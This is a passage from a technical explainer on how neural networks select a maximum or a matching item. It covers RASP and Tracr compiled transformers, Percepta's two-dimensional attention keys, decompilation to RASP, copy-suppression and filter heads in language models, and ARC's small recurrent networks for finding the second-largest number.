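Wu and Cao get around this by letting the transformer generate intermediate tokens before it answers. The head first selects the nearest example and writes its label and position into a new token. At the next step, that position lowers the score of the example already chosen, so the head selects the second nearest. The layer has to run K times, once for each neighbour. They prove, in a simplified setting, that training can find this procedure.

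## Transformers compiled from programs that contain a selection step

A researcher can write the selection as a short program and use a compiler to produce the weights, instead of training a selector or setting its weights one by one. The usual language for this is RASP (Restricted Access Sequence Processing Language), which Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav introduced in 2021. Each of its operations corresponds roughly to a part of a transformer.

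### A program that finds the maximum by counting

A RASP program works on sequences that hold one value per position. For the list 2, 5, 1, 4, the two built-in sequences are `tokens`, which holds the four numbers, and `indices`, which holds their positions, 0, 1, 2 and 3. An elementwise operation changes each value separately, as a feedforward layer does. For example, `3*indices` is 0, 3, 6, 9.

Two operations, `select` and `aggregate`, move information between positions and together correspond to an attention head. `select` builds a table of ones and zeros, with a row for each position that gathers information (the query) and a column for each position it may draw on (the key). A cell is 1 if its query and key meet a given condition, and 0 otherwise. For each row, `aggregate` then averages the values in the columns marked 1. Given the values 10, 20, 30 and 40, the row 0, 1, 0, 1 yields 30,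 the average of 20 and 40. A third operation, `selector_width`, counts the ones in each row.

These operations are enough to find a maximum:

```
larger = select(tokens, tokens, >)
rank   = selector_width(larger)
top    = select(rank, zero, ==)
max    = aggregate(top, tokens)
```

RASP takes the keys first, so the first line marks every key larger than the query. The second line counts these keys. The third line, in which `zero` is a sequence of zeros, marks the items that no other item exceeds, and the fourth returns their value.

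| Query | Row of `larger` | `rank` | Row of `top` | `max` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 2 | 0, 1, 0, 0 | 5 |
| 5 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 1, 0, 0 | 5 |
| 1 | 1, 1, 0, 1 | 3 | 0, 1, 0, 0 | 5 |
| 4 | 0, 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 0, 1, 0, 0 | 5 |

If the last line uses `indices` instead of `tokens`, the program returns the argmax, which is 1 here because RASP counts from 0. This result can be wrong when the largest value appears more than once. In the list 2, 5, 1, 5, both fives have rank 0. Their average is still 5, but the average of their positions is 2, and the value at position 2 is 1. Adding a small position-dependent bonus before the comparison breaks the tie, as it does in soft attention.

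### Counting and direct attention

The four-number model did the same job with one attention head, which gave larger numbers higher scores. RASP can't express that head because a condition in `select` applies to one key and one query at a time, and whether a number is the largest depends on all the others. The program therefore needs two rounds of attention, one to compare the numbers and one to retrieve the largest.

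The extra round makes the result independent of the gap. The table entry is 1 whether a 5 is compared with a 4 or with a 1. Repeated runners-up don't change the result either. For the list 50, 49, 49, 49, 49, the idealised version of the trained head outputs 49, but the program returns 50 because each 49 has a rank of 1 however many of them there are.

The program also compares candidates directly, unlike the trained head. In its first round, it compares every pair, as Maass's circuit of threshold gates does.

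This method works only if every item can draw on every other item, but most transformers in use are causal, so each position can draw only on itself and earlier positions. The ranks for 2, 5, 1, 4 are then 0, 0, 2 and 1, with the 2 ranked 0 because no larger value precedes it. The last position averages 2 and 5 and returns 3.5. The correct answer, 5, is the last item with rank 0, but finding that item means selecting a maximum again, over positions.

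### How Tracr turns a program into weights

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presented a compiler that turns RASP programs into transformer weights. The compiler first lists every value each variable could take, which is possible because the vocabulary and the maximum length are finite. It then builds a feedforward or attention block for each operation, arranges the blocks in layers, and writes out the matrices.

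Each variable has directions reserved for it in the vector that a token carries through the layers. A categorical variable has one direction per possible value. For lists of four, `rank` would have four directions, one for each rank from 0 to 3, and a token with rank 2 would have a 1 in the third. A numerical variable has a single direction, and the vector's component along it is the variable's value.

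For `larger`, the QK circuit contains a table with a 1 wherever the key exceeds the query. Tracr multiplies such tables by 100 before the softmax, so selected items share the weight almost equally and the others get practically none. The theory of temperature from the previous section still applies, but with a gap of 100 between selected and unselected scores, a list with one selected item would need about 10⁴³ unselected items for them to receive half the weight.

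Softmax weights always sum to 1, even when a row of the table is all zeros. Tracr therefore requires every input to begin with a start token. For ordinary selection, this token scores 50, between the 0 of an unselected item and the 100 of a selected one, so it receives the weight only when the program selects nothing.

For counting, the start token scores 100 and always takes part. The head reads a value of 1 from it and 0 from everything else, so with w selected items its output is

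x = 1/(1 + w)

For the input 2, 5, 1, 4, the outputs are 1/3, 1, 1/4 and 1/2. The next feedforward layer computes 1/x − 1 to recover the ranks 2, 0, 3 and 1. Large ranks are hard to tell apart as reciprocals because 1/1,000 and 1/1,001 are nearly equal. Finding the maximum only requires distinguishing rank 0 from the other ranks, and at every input length rank 0 gives an output of 1 while the others give at most 1/2.

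The complete program would use two attention layers with a feedforward layer between them. Lindner and colleagues compiled a sorting program with this layout. For each number, it counts how many others are smaller and uses that count as the number's place in the sorted list.

Tracr cannot compile every RASP program directly. RASP programs can join two selectors with "or", but attention has no simple equivalent. If one item meets both conditions and another meets only one, adding the two selectors' tables gives them scores of 2 and 1. The factor of 100 turns these into 200 and 100, so the first item gets almost all the attention weight, although "or" should treat the two equally. Tracr also accepts only categorical keys and queries in attention, so attention never compares arbitrarily close scores.

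*ALTA* describes another language, with a compiler and an interpreter that runs programs symbolically. It differs from Tracr mainly in that programs can contain loops. The compiler turns them into a Universal Transformer, which applies the same layer repeatedly, whereas Tracr gives each operation a fixed place in a stack of different layers. The counting program needs no loop, but a knockout tournament could use one pass through the loop for each round of comparisons.

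### Percepta's two-dimensional keys

A compiled selector can also retrieve stored data. *Can LLMs Be Computers?* (Tzamos, 2026) describes a transformer that the company Percepta built to execute programs. Its weights contain an interpreter for WebAssembly, a low-level instruction set that C programs can be translated into. The transformer writes each step of the computation as new tokens and recovers the current state by attending to earlier ones. It has seven layers with 18 attention heads each, and each head's keys and queries have only two entries.

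To read memory, a head must find the value stored at a given index i among everything written so far. Percepta gives the entry at index j the key (2j, −j²) and uses the query (i, 1). The score is then

2ij − j² = i² − (i − j)²

The largest possible score is i², at j = i, and the neighbours on both sides score 1 less. For i = 3, the entries at indices 1 to 5 score 5, 8, 9, 8 and 5. If each key had only a single entry, the score would be the query times the key, which is always highest at one end of the range, so the head could pick out only the largest or smallest key.

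With these keys alone, two values stored at the same index would get equal attention scores, and Percepta's hard attention averages tied values. A memory that returns the latest value therefore also needs a tie-break, such as a small bonus for recency in the key's second entry.

Ordinary attention computes a score for every earlier token, so each new token takes longer than the last. Two-dimensional keys allow a shortcut because they are points in a plane and the query is a direction. The highest-scoring key is the point farthest in that direction, which always lies at a corner of the convex hull, the smallest convex shape containing all the points. Scores along the upper edge of the hull rise to a peak and then fall. A search can therefore compare two neighbouring corners, discard those on the lower-scoring side, and repeat. For a million corners, this takes about 20 rounds. Tzamos reports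 generating more than 30,000 tokens per second on an ordinary processor and correctly solving a famously hard Sudoku in under three minutes.

No one outside Percepta appears to have tested the company's own model, but a small independent reconstruction supports the principle. *Yes, LLMs Can Be Computers. Now What?* (austegard.com, 2026) describes how a software architect without a background in machine learning had an AI system rebuild the idea from Percepta's post. The result has 12 instructions and 964 compiled weights, and it produced the same steps as a conventional interpreter on every test program. Lookup was 35 times faster than a full scan at 50,000 entries. This is a personal blog's account of a toy version, so it provides little evidence about Percepta's speed on large programs.

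The same account calls the convex-hull description "slightly misleading", because the speed comes from scores that rise and then fall. Keys of the form (2j, −j²) all lie on a parabola, so every distinct key is a corner of the hull and the hull excludes none. But the search also relies on this rise and fall along the hull for other two-dimensional keys, so the two explanations are compatible.

The shortcut depends on hard attention, because an exact softmax needs every score. With a lead of only 1, softmax would also give the right entry a weight of only about 0.56. Multiplying the query by 10 would raise this to 0.9999, whatever the length of the list, because entries farther away score much lower. *Loom* (2026), which presents another transformer that works as a computer, gives some evidence that replacing softmax with hard attention is harmless. Its hardware version uses argmax instead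 of a softmax sharpened by a factor of 10, and splits attention equally between entries that tie by design. The outputs were identical to the last bit on all tested programs.

Numerical precision is a separate limit. The scores for index i are about i², and standard 32-bit floating-point arithmetic represents every whole number exactly only up to about 16.8 million. The lead of 1 can therefore disappear once indices pass about 4,000, unless the system uses more precise arithmetic or a different numbering.

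### Recovering programs from trained transformers

Compilers show which selectors a transformer can contain, but not which ones training produces. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) did the reverse of compiling and turned trained weights into programs. Their dialect of RASP, D-RASP, uses softmax and allows real numbers in a selector, so it could express the four-number model's head as a single selector whose scores rise with the size of the key.

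The method first rewrites the whole transformer as a program. This rewrite is exact if a linear step can replace each normalisation layer (a layer that rescales the vectors). For a four-layer model that finds the most frequent symbol in a string, the first program has 16,201,616 lines. Huang and colleagues then remove whatever has little effect on the output, which leaves three lines for this model. Finally, they try to replace learned operations with simple ones from a library, such as a hard-max step, which puts a 1 at the largest entry of a vector and 0 everywhere else.

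Small models were trained on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested on inputs of up to 150. Decompilation counted as a success if a program matched the model on at least 90% of random inputs. A match required the same prediction at every position that counted in training.

| Kind of task | Tasks | Models accurate on longer inputs | Of these, decompiled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic | 11 | 8 | 8 |
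| Formal languages | 17 | 14 | 9 |

The eight algorithmic successes were sorting, counting from one number to another, three kinds of copying, and three tasks about the most frequent symbol. For the other three algorithmic tasks (copying with repeated symbols, parity and binary addition), no model stayed accurate on longer inputs and none could be decompiled. A program can meet the 90% threshold and still differ from its model on up to one input in ten, so these programs are close approximations of the models.

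The program for the most frequent symbol averages the tokens into a histogram and passes this directly to the output scores, without a hard-max step. As in the four-number model, the final comparison takes place at the output, where the symbol with the highest score becomes the prediction.

The sorting program has a step that behaves like a hard-max. Given 10, 15, 4 and 9, the model writes the sorted list one number at a time. After it has written 9, the attention scores are highest for numbers slightly larger than 9, so 10 gets the most weight and 15 gets less. A feedforward step then turns this mixture into a nearly pure 10. After 15, no larger number remains, so the attention spreads out and the same feedforward step produces the token that ends the list.

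Huang and colleagues could not replace this step with the library's hard-max. One likely reason is that an exact hard-max always produces a winner, whereas the learned step must also detect when there is none. They kept the learned function and inferred what it does from twelve sample inputs, which is weaker evidence than a successful replacement would have been.

This algorithm repeatedly selects the next larger number, whereas the sorting program that Lindner and colleagues compiled counts how many numbers are smaller than each one and orders the whole list at once. The difference comes partly from the task, since the trained model had to write its answer token by token. The method varied little between training runs, as all ten sorting models that Huang and colleagues trained from different random starting points could be decompiled and yielded only two distinct programs.

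### Compiled networks as test cases

Researchers seldom know in advance how a trained network works, so they cannot easily tell whether an interpretability tool has explained it correctly. With a compiled network, they can compare the tool's findings with the program it was compiled from. Conmy and colleagues used Tracr this way in 2023 to evaluate a method that automatically searches for the parts of a transformer responsible for a behaviour.

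The counting program would make a demanding test because its second head puts all its weight on the largest number, just as a head that attended directly to the highest score would. A tool that examined only this head would miss the comparisons, which happen a layer earlier. To pass, a tool would have to find the table of pairs and the variable that holds each item's rank. A later section covers the harder question of whether such mechanisms can be told apart in a trained network.

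A tool that works on a compiled network may not work on a trained one. Tracr gives each variable its own directions and aligns them with individual entries of the vector, so a person can read off the values. Trained networks usually pack many variables into overlapping directions. Lindner and colleagues therefore recommend treating tests on compiled networks as a minimum requirement. A sound method might also fail these tests because it relies on some feature of trained networks that compiled ones lack.

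To make a compiled network more realistic, Lindner and colleagues trained a matrix that compresses its vectors into fewer dimensions, keeping all other weights fixed. The compressed sorting network was still almost perfectly accurate, but the similarity between its layers' outputs and the original ones stayed around 0.8, where 1 would be a match. The original network used a separate direction for each possible target position of a number, while the compressed one seems to store the position as a size along a single direction. After compression, the program no longer described the network exactly.

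In *Tracr-Injection*, Vergara-Browne and Soto (2025) tried to put known programs into an existing language model, GPT-2-large. They trained it to solve three tasks while keeping a copy of the compiled network's variables in its own vectors. The variables could be read back, and adding noise to them damaged the answers more than adding noise in random directions. When the task was to count the letter x in a sequence, accuracy was 99.2% on inputs like those used in training but 2.8% on sequences three times as long. A model trained without the program scored 3.5% on the longer sequences. On bracket matching at triple length, the model with the program scored 98.5%, compared with 88.6% for the model without it. The injected program therefore reliably describes the model's behavior only on inputs like those used in training. It doesn't guarantee correct results on other inputs even for simple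 counting, from which a maximum could be built.

Compiling a program directly into a modern language model avoids this training, but normalisation makes it harder. Sah (2026) explains in *A CPU Inside an LLM* that Tracr is designed for networks without normalisation, while current models rescale their vectors at every layer by factors that can vary more than 250-fold between tokens. A fixed threshold or attention score therefore has no consistent meaning. Sah's compiler cancels the unknown factor by carrying a reference value that the network rescales along with the data. When there is nothing to select, its attention heads default to the current token, with a stored value of zero, instead of the start token that Tracr uses. With arithmetic circuits added in this way, two models with three and four billion parameters reached 99.17% and 100% accuracy on six-digit problems.

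## Attention heads that suppress or filter candidates in a list sorter and in language models

A transformer that sorts a list by writing it out one number at a time selects, at each step, the smallest number larger than the one it just wrote. The sorting model that Huang and colleagues decompiled does this with the help of a feedforward layer. Urdshals and Urdshals (2025) studied attention-only models in *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers*. Their standard model has one layer with two heads, and its vocabulary of 52 tokens consists of the numbers from 0 to 50 and a separator. The input is a list of ten different numbers followed by the separator, after which the model writes the sorted list.

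### How the sorter picks the next number

Suppose the list is 8, 3, 5 and the model has just written 3. The 3 supplies the query. The QK circuit gives the highest scores to numbers just above 3, lower scores to much larger numbers, and low scores to 3 itself. The 5 therefore gets more attention than the 8, and the OV circuit copies it to the output. At the next step the 5 supplies the query, and the 8 is the only larger number in the list.

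The query hardly mattered in the four-number model, but here it sets a lower limit on the answer. Both models use softmax to compare the numbers.

The scores have to fall more steeply when the numbers are closer together. If the score fell by 1 per unit, the 5 would get e³, or about 20, times the weight of the 8, but only 2.7 times the weight of a 6. Urdshals and Urdshals measured the slope relative to the overall size of the weights and multiplied it by the average spacing of neighbouring numbers in the sorted training lists. For models whose heads split the range of numbers between them, the product stayed near 0.5 across a wide range of spacings, so training on more closely spaced numbers produced a steeper slope by this measure, roughly in proportion.

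### Splitting the numbers or suppressing a copy

Early in training, both heads attend to and copy overlapping ranges of numbers. They then specialise, usually in one of two ways.

In vocabulary splitting, each of the two heads copies only its own stretches of the range, with no overlap. Urdshals and Urdshals suggest that short stretches help with closely spaced numbers, because a score that falls across only a few numbers can fall more steeply.

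In copy suppression, one of the two heads copies every number. The other attends in much the same way, but its OV circuit has the opposite sign, so it lowers the output score of each number it attends to.

The spacing in the training lists largely determines which of these outcomes occurs. Lists drawn at random have an average spacing of 4.7, and the heads of a model trained on them split the range. When Urdshals and Urdshals removed widely spaced lists until the average was 2.2, one head became a suppressor. The variance of the spacing also matters, as the table shows for lists of ten numbers. Low variance can also produce a model in which one head does nearly all the sorting and the other is almost inactive.

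| Training lists | Average spacing | Variance | End state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, widely spaced lists removed | 2.0 | 1.6 | One head sorts |
| | 2.2 to 2.4 | 2.2 to 2.7 | Copy suppression |
| | 2.7 to 3.3 | 3.9 to 6.3 | Vocabulary splitting |
| Random | 4.7 | 14.7 | Vocabulary splitting |
| Built from a limited set of spacings | 4.0 to 5.1 | 2.0 to 6.8 | One head sorts |
| | 5.1 to 5.2 | 7.6 to 10.5 | Copy suppression |
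| | 5.2 | 10.8 to 11.0 | Vocabulary splitting |

The average spacing and variance do not fully determine the result. Lists of 22 numbers with an average spacing of 2.3 and a variance of 2.6 led to vocabulary splitting, while lists of ten numbers with almost the same statistics led to suppression. Urdshals and Urdshals tried only a few random starting points, so the exact boundaries may shift.

Their explanation involves weight decay, which keeps pushing weights towards zero during training. On less varied lists a second head helps only a little, so weight decay shrinks it. Below a certain size it no longer has more effect than the first head in any part of the range, but it can still make small corrections throughout. On still simpler lists even these corrections help too little to justify the weights they need.

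### A suppressor that raises confidence

Urdshals and Urdshals replaced the suppressing head's output with its average. The model sorted just as accurately, but its output probabilities became more spread out and its loss (the error measure that training minimises) rose slightly. The head had therefore been making the model more confident in answers that were already right.

This is odd because a head that subtracts from the scores could shrink the leader's margin. Suppose the copying head adds 18 to the right number's output score and 2 to the runner-up's. If the suppressing head divides its attention in the same proportions, it might subtract 3.6 and 0.4, reducing the lead from 16 to 12.8. The head could still raise confidence if it subtracted more from the runner-up than from the leader, or if the normalisation before the output magnified what was left. The ablation does not show which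 of these happens.

The two heads work in parallel, so the suppressing head receives no information about how strongly the copying head favours each number. The amount it subtracts depends on its own attention weights, which also depend on the rest of the list because softmax normalises them together. In MAXNET, by contrast, each candidate reduces the others' activity by an amount that depends on its own current activity.

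### Steering attention away from a repeated name

Researchers first described suppression of this general kind in a pretrained language model, GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 attention heads. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) gave it unfinished sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right continuation is "Mary". Across 100,000 sentences, the model scored the right name above the other 99.3% of the time. The average lead was 3.56 logits, and a lead of that size makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one.

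To find the heads responsible, Wang and colleagues used path patching, a form of activation patching that changes only what one component passes directly to another. They replaced a head's contribution with the one it makes in a sentence with three unrelated names, and measured how far the lead fell. The selection has three steps:

1. At the second "John", some heads detect that the name has occurred before and record where.
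2. Four S-Inhibition heads (S stands for subject) carry this information to the end of the sentence. There it changes the queries of later heads so that they attend less to "John".
3. Three name-mover heads attend to the remaining name and copy it. On average, they give "Mary" 0.59 of their attention.

The S-Inhibition heads send two signals, one about the position of the first "John" and one about the name itself. Wang and colleagues separated them by patching in signals from altered sentences. If P is 1 for the original position signal and −1 for the opposite one, and N does the same for the name, with 0 for an unrelated name, then

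lead of "Mary" ≈ 2.31·P + 0.99·N

Reversing the position signal alone makes the model prefer "John", with a measured lead of −0.99 for "Mary". Reversing both signals lowers that lead to −3.16.

Repetition triggers the suppression, and neither signal measures how strongly "John" competes with the other name. If the model follows the rule "avoid the repeated name", it should have trouble when both names are repeated. Wang and colleagues added a sentence about Mary in the middle, and the model preferred "John" in 23.4% of cases, up from 0.7%. When the extra sentence mentioned John instead, the error rate was 0.4%, so a third mention did not make the model more likely to choose "John". The model still got most of the sentences with two repeated names right, so it must use other cues as well.

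The competition in this circuit comes from the softmax in the name-mover heads. Any attention that "John" loses must go to other tokens, and much of it goes to "Mary".

The account has held up in outline, but Wang and colleagues reported gaps in it. Their circuit of 26 heads reproduces 87% of the lead, but removing certain sets of heads affected the circuit and the full model very differently. Knocking out all three name movers reduced the lead by only 5%, because other heads took over. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of 79.7% for the same model, with the right name as the expected next token. This is consistent with the 99.3% figure, which is based on comparing only the two names with each other.

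### Copy suppression in GPT-2

Wang and colleagues also found two heads that attended to the right answer, "Mary", and lowered its score. They guessed that this kept the model from being too confident. In *Copy Suppression* (2023), McDougall, Conmy and colleagues examined the stronger head, head 7 in layer 10 (counting from zero), on ordinary web text and gave a more general explanation.

For the text "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love" because it has just appeared. The head detects this prediction, attends back to the earlier "love" and lowers its score, which helps "war" to win. McDougall and colleagues checked both halves of the mechanism in the weights:

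- In the QK circuit, they set the query to the prediction of a single token. For 95.72% of the vocabulary, the head then attended most to that same token.
- In the OV circuit, 84.70% of tokens are among the ten that the head suppresses most when it attends to them.

They then deleted everything the head does except copy suppression. This preserved 76.9% of the head's effect on the model's output probabilities but only 45% of the absolute changes in loss.

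Suppression here does depend on how strong a candidate is. On the name task, McDougall and colleagues replaced the name movers' input to this head with the output they produce for unrelated names. The gap between the head's attention to "Mary" and to "John" almost disappeared. When they amplified a name mover's output instead, the head attended to "Mary" more.

But this dependence is the opposite of the one in winner-take-all. MAXNET reduces the leading candidate least, so its lead grows. Copy suppression lowers a candidate that has already appeared in the text, and lowers it more when the model predicts it more strongly, which narrows its lead if it is in front. On the name task the effect is too weak to change the winner, but in "All's fair in love and" it helps a different word win. The head does not suppress strong candidates that have not appeared before, so suppression depends on both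 a candidate's strength and whether it has already appeared.

In GPT-2 the suppressing head spreads out the output probabilities and reduces overconfidence, whereas suppression in the list sorter has the opposite effect. Urdshals and Urdshals suggest that suppression adjusts confidence to accuracy in both models. Their sorter is almost always right, so it benefits from higher confidence, whereas a language model often predicts the wrong word. This explanation is plausible, but the two mechanisms also differ in structure, because the GPT-2 head comes after the copying heads and can respond to their output. The GPT-2 head improves predictions on average, but McDougall and colleagues found that it made them worse almost as often as it made them better.

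Copy suppression also partly explains why the model could still do the name task without the name movers. With no strong prediction of "Mary", the two suppressing heads have little to suppress. McDougall and colleagues attribute 39% of the compensation to this reduced suppression. Wang and colleagues had suspected that the compensation came from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network. McDougall and colleagues found weaker copy suppression in Pythia models trained without dropout.

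Researchers have only partly explained what triggers the head. When McDougall and colleagues recomputed its attention using only how strongly the model was predicting each token, they recovered 25% of its effect. Including related words and adding learned corrections for each token raised this to 61%.

### Listing answers without repeating one

The "already mentioned" rule is easier to see in a task with several right answers. In *Promote, Suppress, Iterate*, Yan and Jia (2025) asked Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B to name three cities in a country, three songs by an artist or three films with an actor.

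Yan and Jia found that the models promote all the answers at every step, including those already given, mostly through the feedforward layers. From layer 28 on, attention heads attend to the earlier answers and lower their scores, and the feedforward layers strengthen the effect. The models could instead have steered attention away from earlier answers, as GPT-2 does with names, and promoted a different answer at each step.

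If the model has already named Los Angeles and San Francisco, it lowers the scores of both, so Seattle can have the highest score at the output without having to suppress either of them. Yan and Jia did not test whether a stronger earlier answer receives more suppression, as it would in GPT-2. They also analysed only cases in which all three answers were correct, so their results do not show how the mechanism fails.

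### Filter heads

The heads described so far lower the scores of candidates or draw attention away from them. In *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads*, Sharma, Rogers and colleagues (2025) found heads that instead pick out the items meeting a condition. When a model is given the options bus, peach, scooter, phone and pen and asked to find the fruit, these heads attend to "peach". The query at the end of the prompt encodes the condition, and each item's key encodes what the item is.

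Sharma and colleagues located these heads in Llama-70B by taking the queries from one prompt, such as one asking for a fruit, and putting them into another that asked for a vehicle in a different list. If a query carries the condition, the model should now choose the fruit in the second list. Patching one head often had too little effect because other heads counteracted the change, so the researchers trained a mask to find a small set of heads that together had the desired effect. They found 79 heads, less than 2% of the total.

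The table shows how often moving the queries of a set of heads made the model choose the item that met the transferred condition. Sharma and colleagues used object types to locate the heads in both models.

| Condition | Llama-70B | Gemma-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Type of object | 86% | 82% |
| Profession | 84% | 77% |
| Country of a landmark | 58% | 41% |
| Nationality | 50% | 31% |
| Rhyme | 4% | 2% |

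In Gemma-27B, queries from English prompts worked 78% to 85% of the time in Spanish, French, Hindi and Thai. In Llama-70B, the success rate for nationality rose from 50% to 63% when the prompt first asked the model to recall each person's nationality. This fits the idea that the keys must already contain the relevant fact. The model can answer the rhyming questions used in the test, so it must find rhymes in some other way.

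The heads are also necessary for picking an item. On prompts that Llama-70B normally gets right, ablating them reduced accuracy to 22.5%, while ablating the same number of random heads left it at 99.6%. Counting the matching items relies on them much less, since ablating the heads that Sharma and colleagues located for that task reduced accuracy only to 89.8%.

When the question comes before the list, the model instead mostly checks each item as it reads it and stores the result with that item. When Sharma and colleagues replaced the stored information with information from neutral text, accuracy fell to 46%. The same change left accuracy at 96% when the question came after the list.

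Filter heads are concentrated in the middle layers, so findings about an individual head may not carry over to other models. Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, trained GPT-style models repeatedly from different random starting points and looked for heads with matching attention patterns. In one eight-layer model, the average similarity of the best matches fell from 1.0 in the first layer to about 0.70 in the fifth. Filtering may be more stable across models than the individual heads that do it, since Sharma and colleagues found filter heads in four models from two families.

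### Why a condition is not a ranking

A filter can judge each item separately, as the threshold units in the first section do, because whether a peach is a fruit does not depend on the rest of the list. Finding the largest number requires comparing items, since 49 may be the maximum in one list and not in another. In RASP, a single `select` can express a filter, while the counting program for the maximum needs two.

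The softmax in a filter head still makes the attention on each item depend on the scores of the others. A head that ranked items by how fruit-like they are and attended to the top one would give the same answer as a filter on a list with exactly one fruit. Most of the transfer tests used such lists, so they do not distinguish filtering from ranking.

Sharma and colleagues' test of combined conditions leaves a similar question open. They added the query for "fruit" to the query for "vehicle", and the model chose an item that met either condition 65% of the time. This makes sense because attention scores are dot products:

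(q₁ + q₂) · k = q₁ · k + q₂ · k

An item that met both conditions would score higher than an item that met only one, which is the problem Tracr has with "or". That could not happen here because only one item in each list met either condition.

Some of Sharma and colleagues' tasks involve several matching items, such as finding the first building in a list that includes a church and a temple. The filter can narrow the list to those two, but the model then has to choose between them by position. Many of the same heads contribute to this task, and ablating the 81 heads identified for it reduced accuracy to 13.1%. The researchers did not work out how the model makes the final choice.

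The filter heads do not single out the right item in example prompts that depend on alphabetical order, where an item's place depends on the rest of the list. This is weak evidence about ranking in general because it comes from a few attention plots. The heads fail in the same way on letter counting, which can be done for each word separately, so the failures may have more to do with spelling than with ranking.

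## Small recurrent networks trained to find the second-largest number

A recurrent network has access only to its current state, so it has to start comparing the numbers before the list is complete, whereas a transformer can attend to the whole list when it makes its choice. ARC's *AlgZoo*, released in January 2026, is a collection of very small trained networks, with 8 to 1,408 parameters, that includes a family of recurrent networks trained to find the second-largest number. ARC offers the collection as test cases for interpretability research because most of the networks are hard to explain fully even at this size. The largest one that ARC more or less understands has 32 parameters.

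### The task and the update rule

The networks must output the position of the second-largest number in a list. Each network has a fixed number of units, whose activities form the state h. The state starts at zero and changes with each input x:

h ← ReLU(W·h + w·x)

The matrix W holds the weights between units, and w holds one input weight for each unit. After the last input, a third set of weights turns the state into one score per position, and the network's answer is the position with the highest score. ARC measures accuracy on lists of numbers drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

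Whether a number is the second largest depends on the numbers before and after it. In the list 2, 5, 1, 4, the 2 is the largest at first, becomes the second largest when the 5 arrives, and drops to third when the 4 arrives. Tracking only the maximum would miss the last change, because the maximum stays at 5. An ordinary program would store the two largest numbers so far, along with their positions, and compare each new number with both.

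The network has to do all this with weighted sums and ReLUs, using the same weights at every step. It also has no step counter, since its only input is the numbers. But the lists for a given network always have the same length, so at the end of a list, how many steps ago a number arrived determines its position.

### Two numbers and ten parameters

In a list of two numbers, the second largest is simply the smaller one. The network for this case has two units, A and B, and ten weights. ARC found a setting of the weights that makes it exact:

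A ← ReLU(−A + B + x)

B ← ReLU(A − B − x)

score of position 1 = A − B

score of position 2 = B − A

The table shows one pair of numbers in both orders.

| List | After the first number | After the second number | Scores | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 5 | A = 2, B = 0 | A = ReLU(−2 + 5) = 3, B = ReLU(2 − 5) = 0 | 3, −3 | Position 1 |
| 5, 2 | A = 5, B = 0 | A = ReLU(−5 + 2) = 0, B = ReLU(5 − 2) = 3 | −3, 3 | Position 2 |

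If the first number is negative, B stores its absolute value instead, so after −2, A is 0 and B is 2. A − B always equals the first number, so the second step compares the two numbers directly. The answer is right for every pair except an exact tie, when both scores are zero.

The trained version makes an error on about 1 pair in 13,000. Its weights have the same signs as the hand-set ones but different sizes. Suppose that the first number, x₁, is positive. After a harmless rescaling of the units, the second number, x₂, leaves them at

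A = ReLU(x₂ − p·x₁) and B = ReLU(r·x₁ − x₂)

where p is at most 1 and r is at least 1. If x₂ is much larger than x₁, only A is active, and if it is much smaller, only B is. Both cases give the right answer. Near a tie both units are active, and the answer depends on how well their effects balance. With p = 0.5, r = 1.5 and equal output weights, for example, the balance would be perfect:

B − A = (1.5x₁ − x₂) − (x₂ − 0.5x₁) = 2(x₁ − x₂)

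In the trained network, the multipliers of x₁ and x₂ near a tie agree to about one part in 2,048. If one plots each pair of numbers as a point in the plane, this small mismatch turns the boundary between the two answers away from the line x₁ = x₂ by about 1/4,096 of a radian. A random pair is equally likely to lie in any direction from the origin, and the boundary has two ends, so the chance of an error is

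2 · (1/4,096) / 2π ≈ 1/13,000

This is very close to the error rate that ARC measured.

### What counts as a full explanation

ARC calls the calculation above a mechanistic estimate. It derives the network's accuracy from the weights, without assuming that untested inputs behave like tested ones. The estimate does not have to come with a guarantee, unlike the proofs for the four-number transformer.

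One way to judge such an estimate is to compare its error with that of sampling, given the same amount of computation. Sampling runs the network on random lists and counts the right answers. For the two-number network, the estimate took a handful of operations to reach a precision that would have required tens of thousands of samples.

ARC's stricter test, surprise accounting, counts how many unlikely facts an explanation relies on. The unit is the bit, the surprise of a single coin flip. Finding that a weight is positive costs one bit, because it could as easily have been negative. Anything still surprising about the network's accuracy after the explanation is added to the bill. ARC speaks of full understanding when the total is no larger than the number of bits of optimisation that went into selecting the network. The bill for the two-number network is as follows:

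| Fact checked | Bits |
|---|---|
| The signs of all ten weights, and whether each of the four weights between units is larger or smaller than 1 in size | 14 |
| Which multiplier is larger in each of the four regions away from a tie | 4 |
| The near-equality of the multipliers in each of the two regions around a tie | 22 |

The total is 40 bits. ARC considers this a plausible match for the work that training did, since training probably had to make the multipliers almost equal. ARC does not measure that work independently, so the conclusion that the network is fully understood is partly a judgement.

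Checking regions one by one soon becomes impractical, because their number grows exponentially with the number of steps. The next network in the study has four units and 32 parameters, and finds the second largest of three numbers with 98.5% accuracy. ARC used approximate symmetries in the network's weights to avoid many of the checks. The resulting estimates were roughly as efficient as sampling. The analysis led to a handmade version of the network with 99.99% accuracy.

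### A running maximum in two neurons

The network that ARC could not fully explain has 16 neurons, numbered 0 to 15, and 432 parameters. It takes a list of ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. Checking its regions one by one is infeasible, so ARC looked for groups of neurons with a recognisable function.

Neurons 2 and 4 form such a group, since they receive almost nothing from the other 14. After rescaling, their weights are close to whole numbers, and the pair approximately follows

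n₂ ← ReLU(n₂ + n₄)

n₄ ← ReLU(x − n₂ − n₄)

where the right-hand sides use the values from the previous step. The sum n₂ + n₄ is the largest number so far, or zero if every number so far is negative. When a new number arrives, neuron 4 compares it with this running maximum and keeps the excess, if there is any. Neuron 2 takes over the old maximum. Their new sum is the old maximum plus the increase, as in the pairwise formula from the first section.

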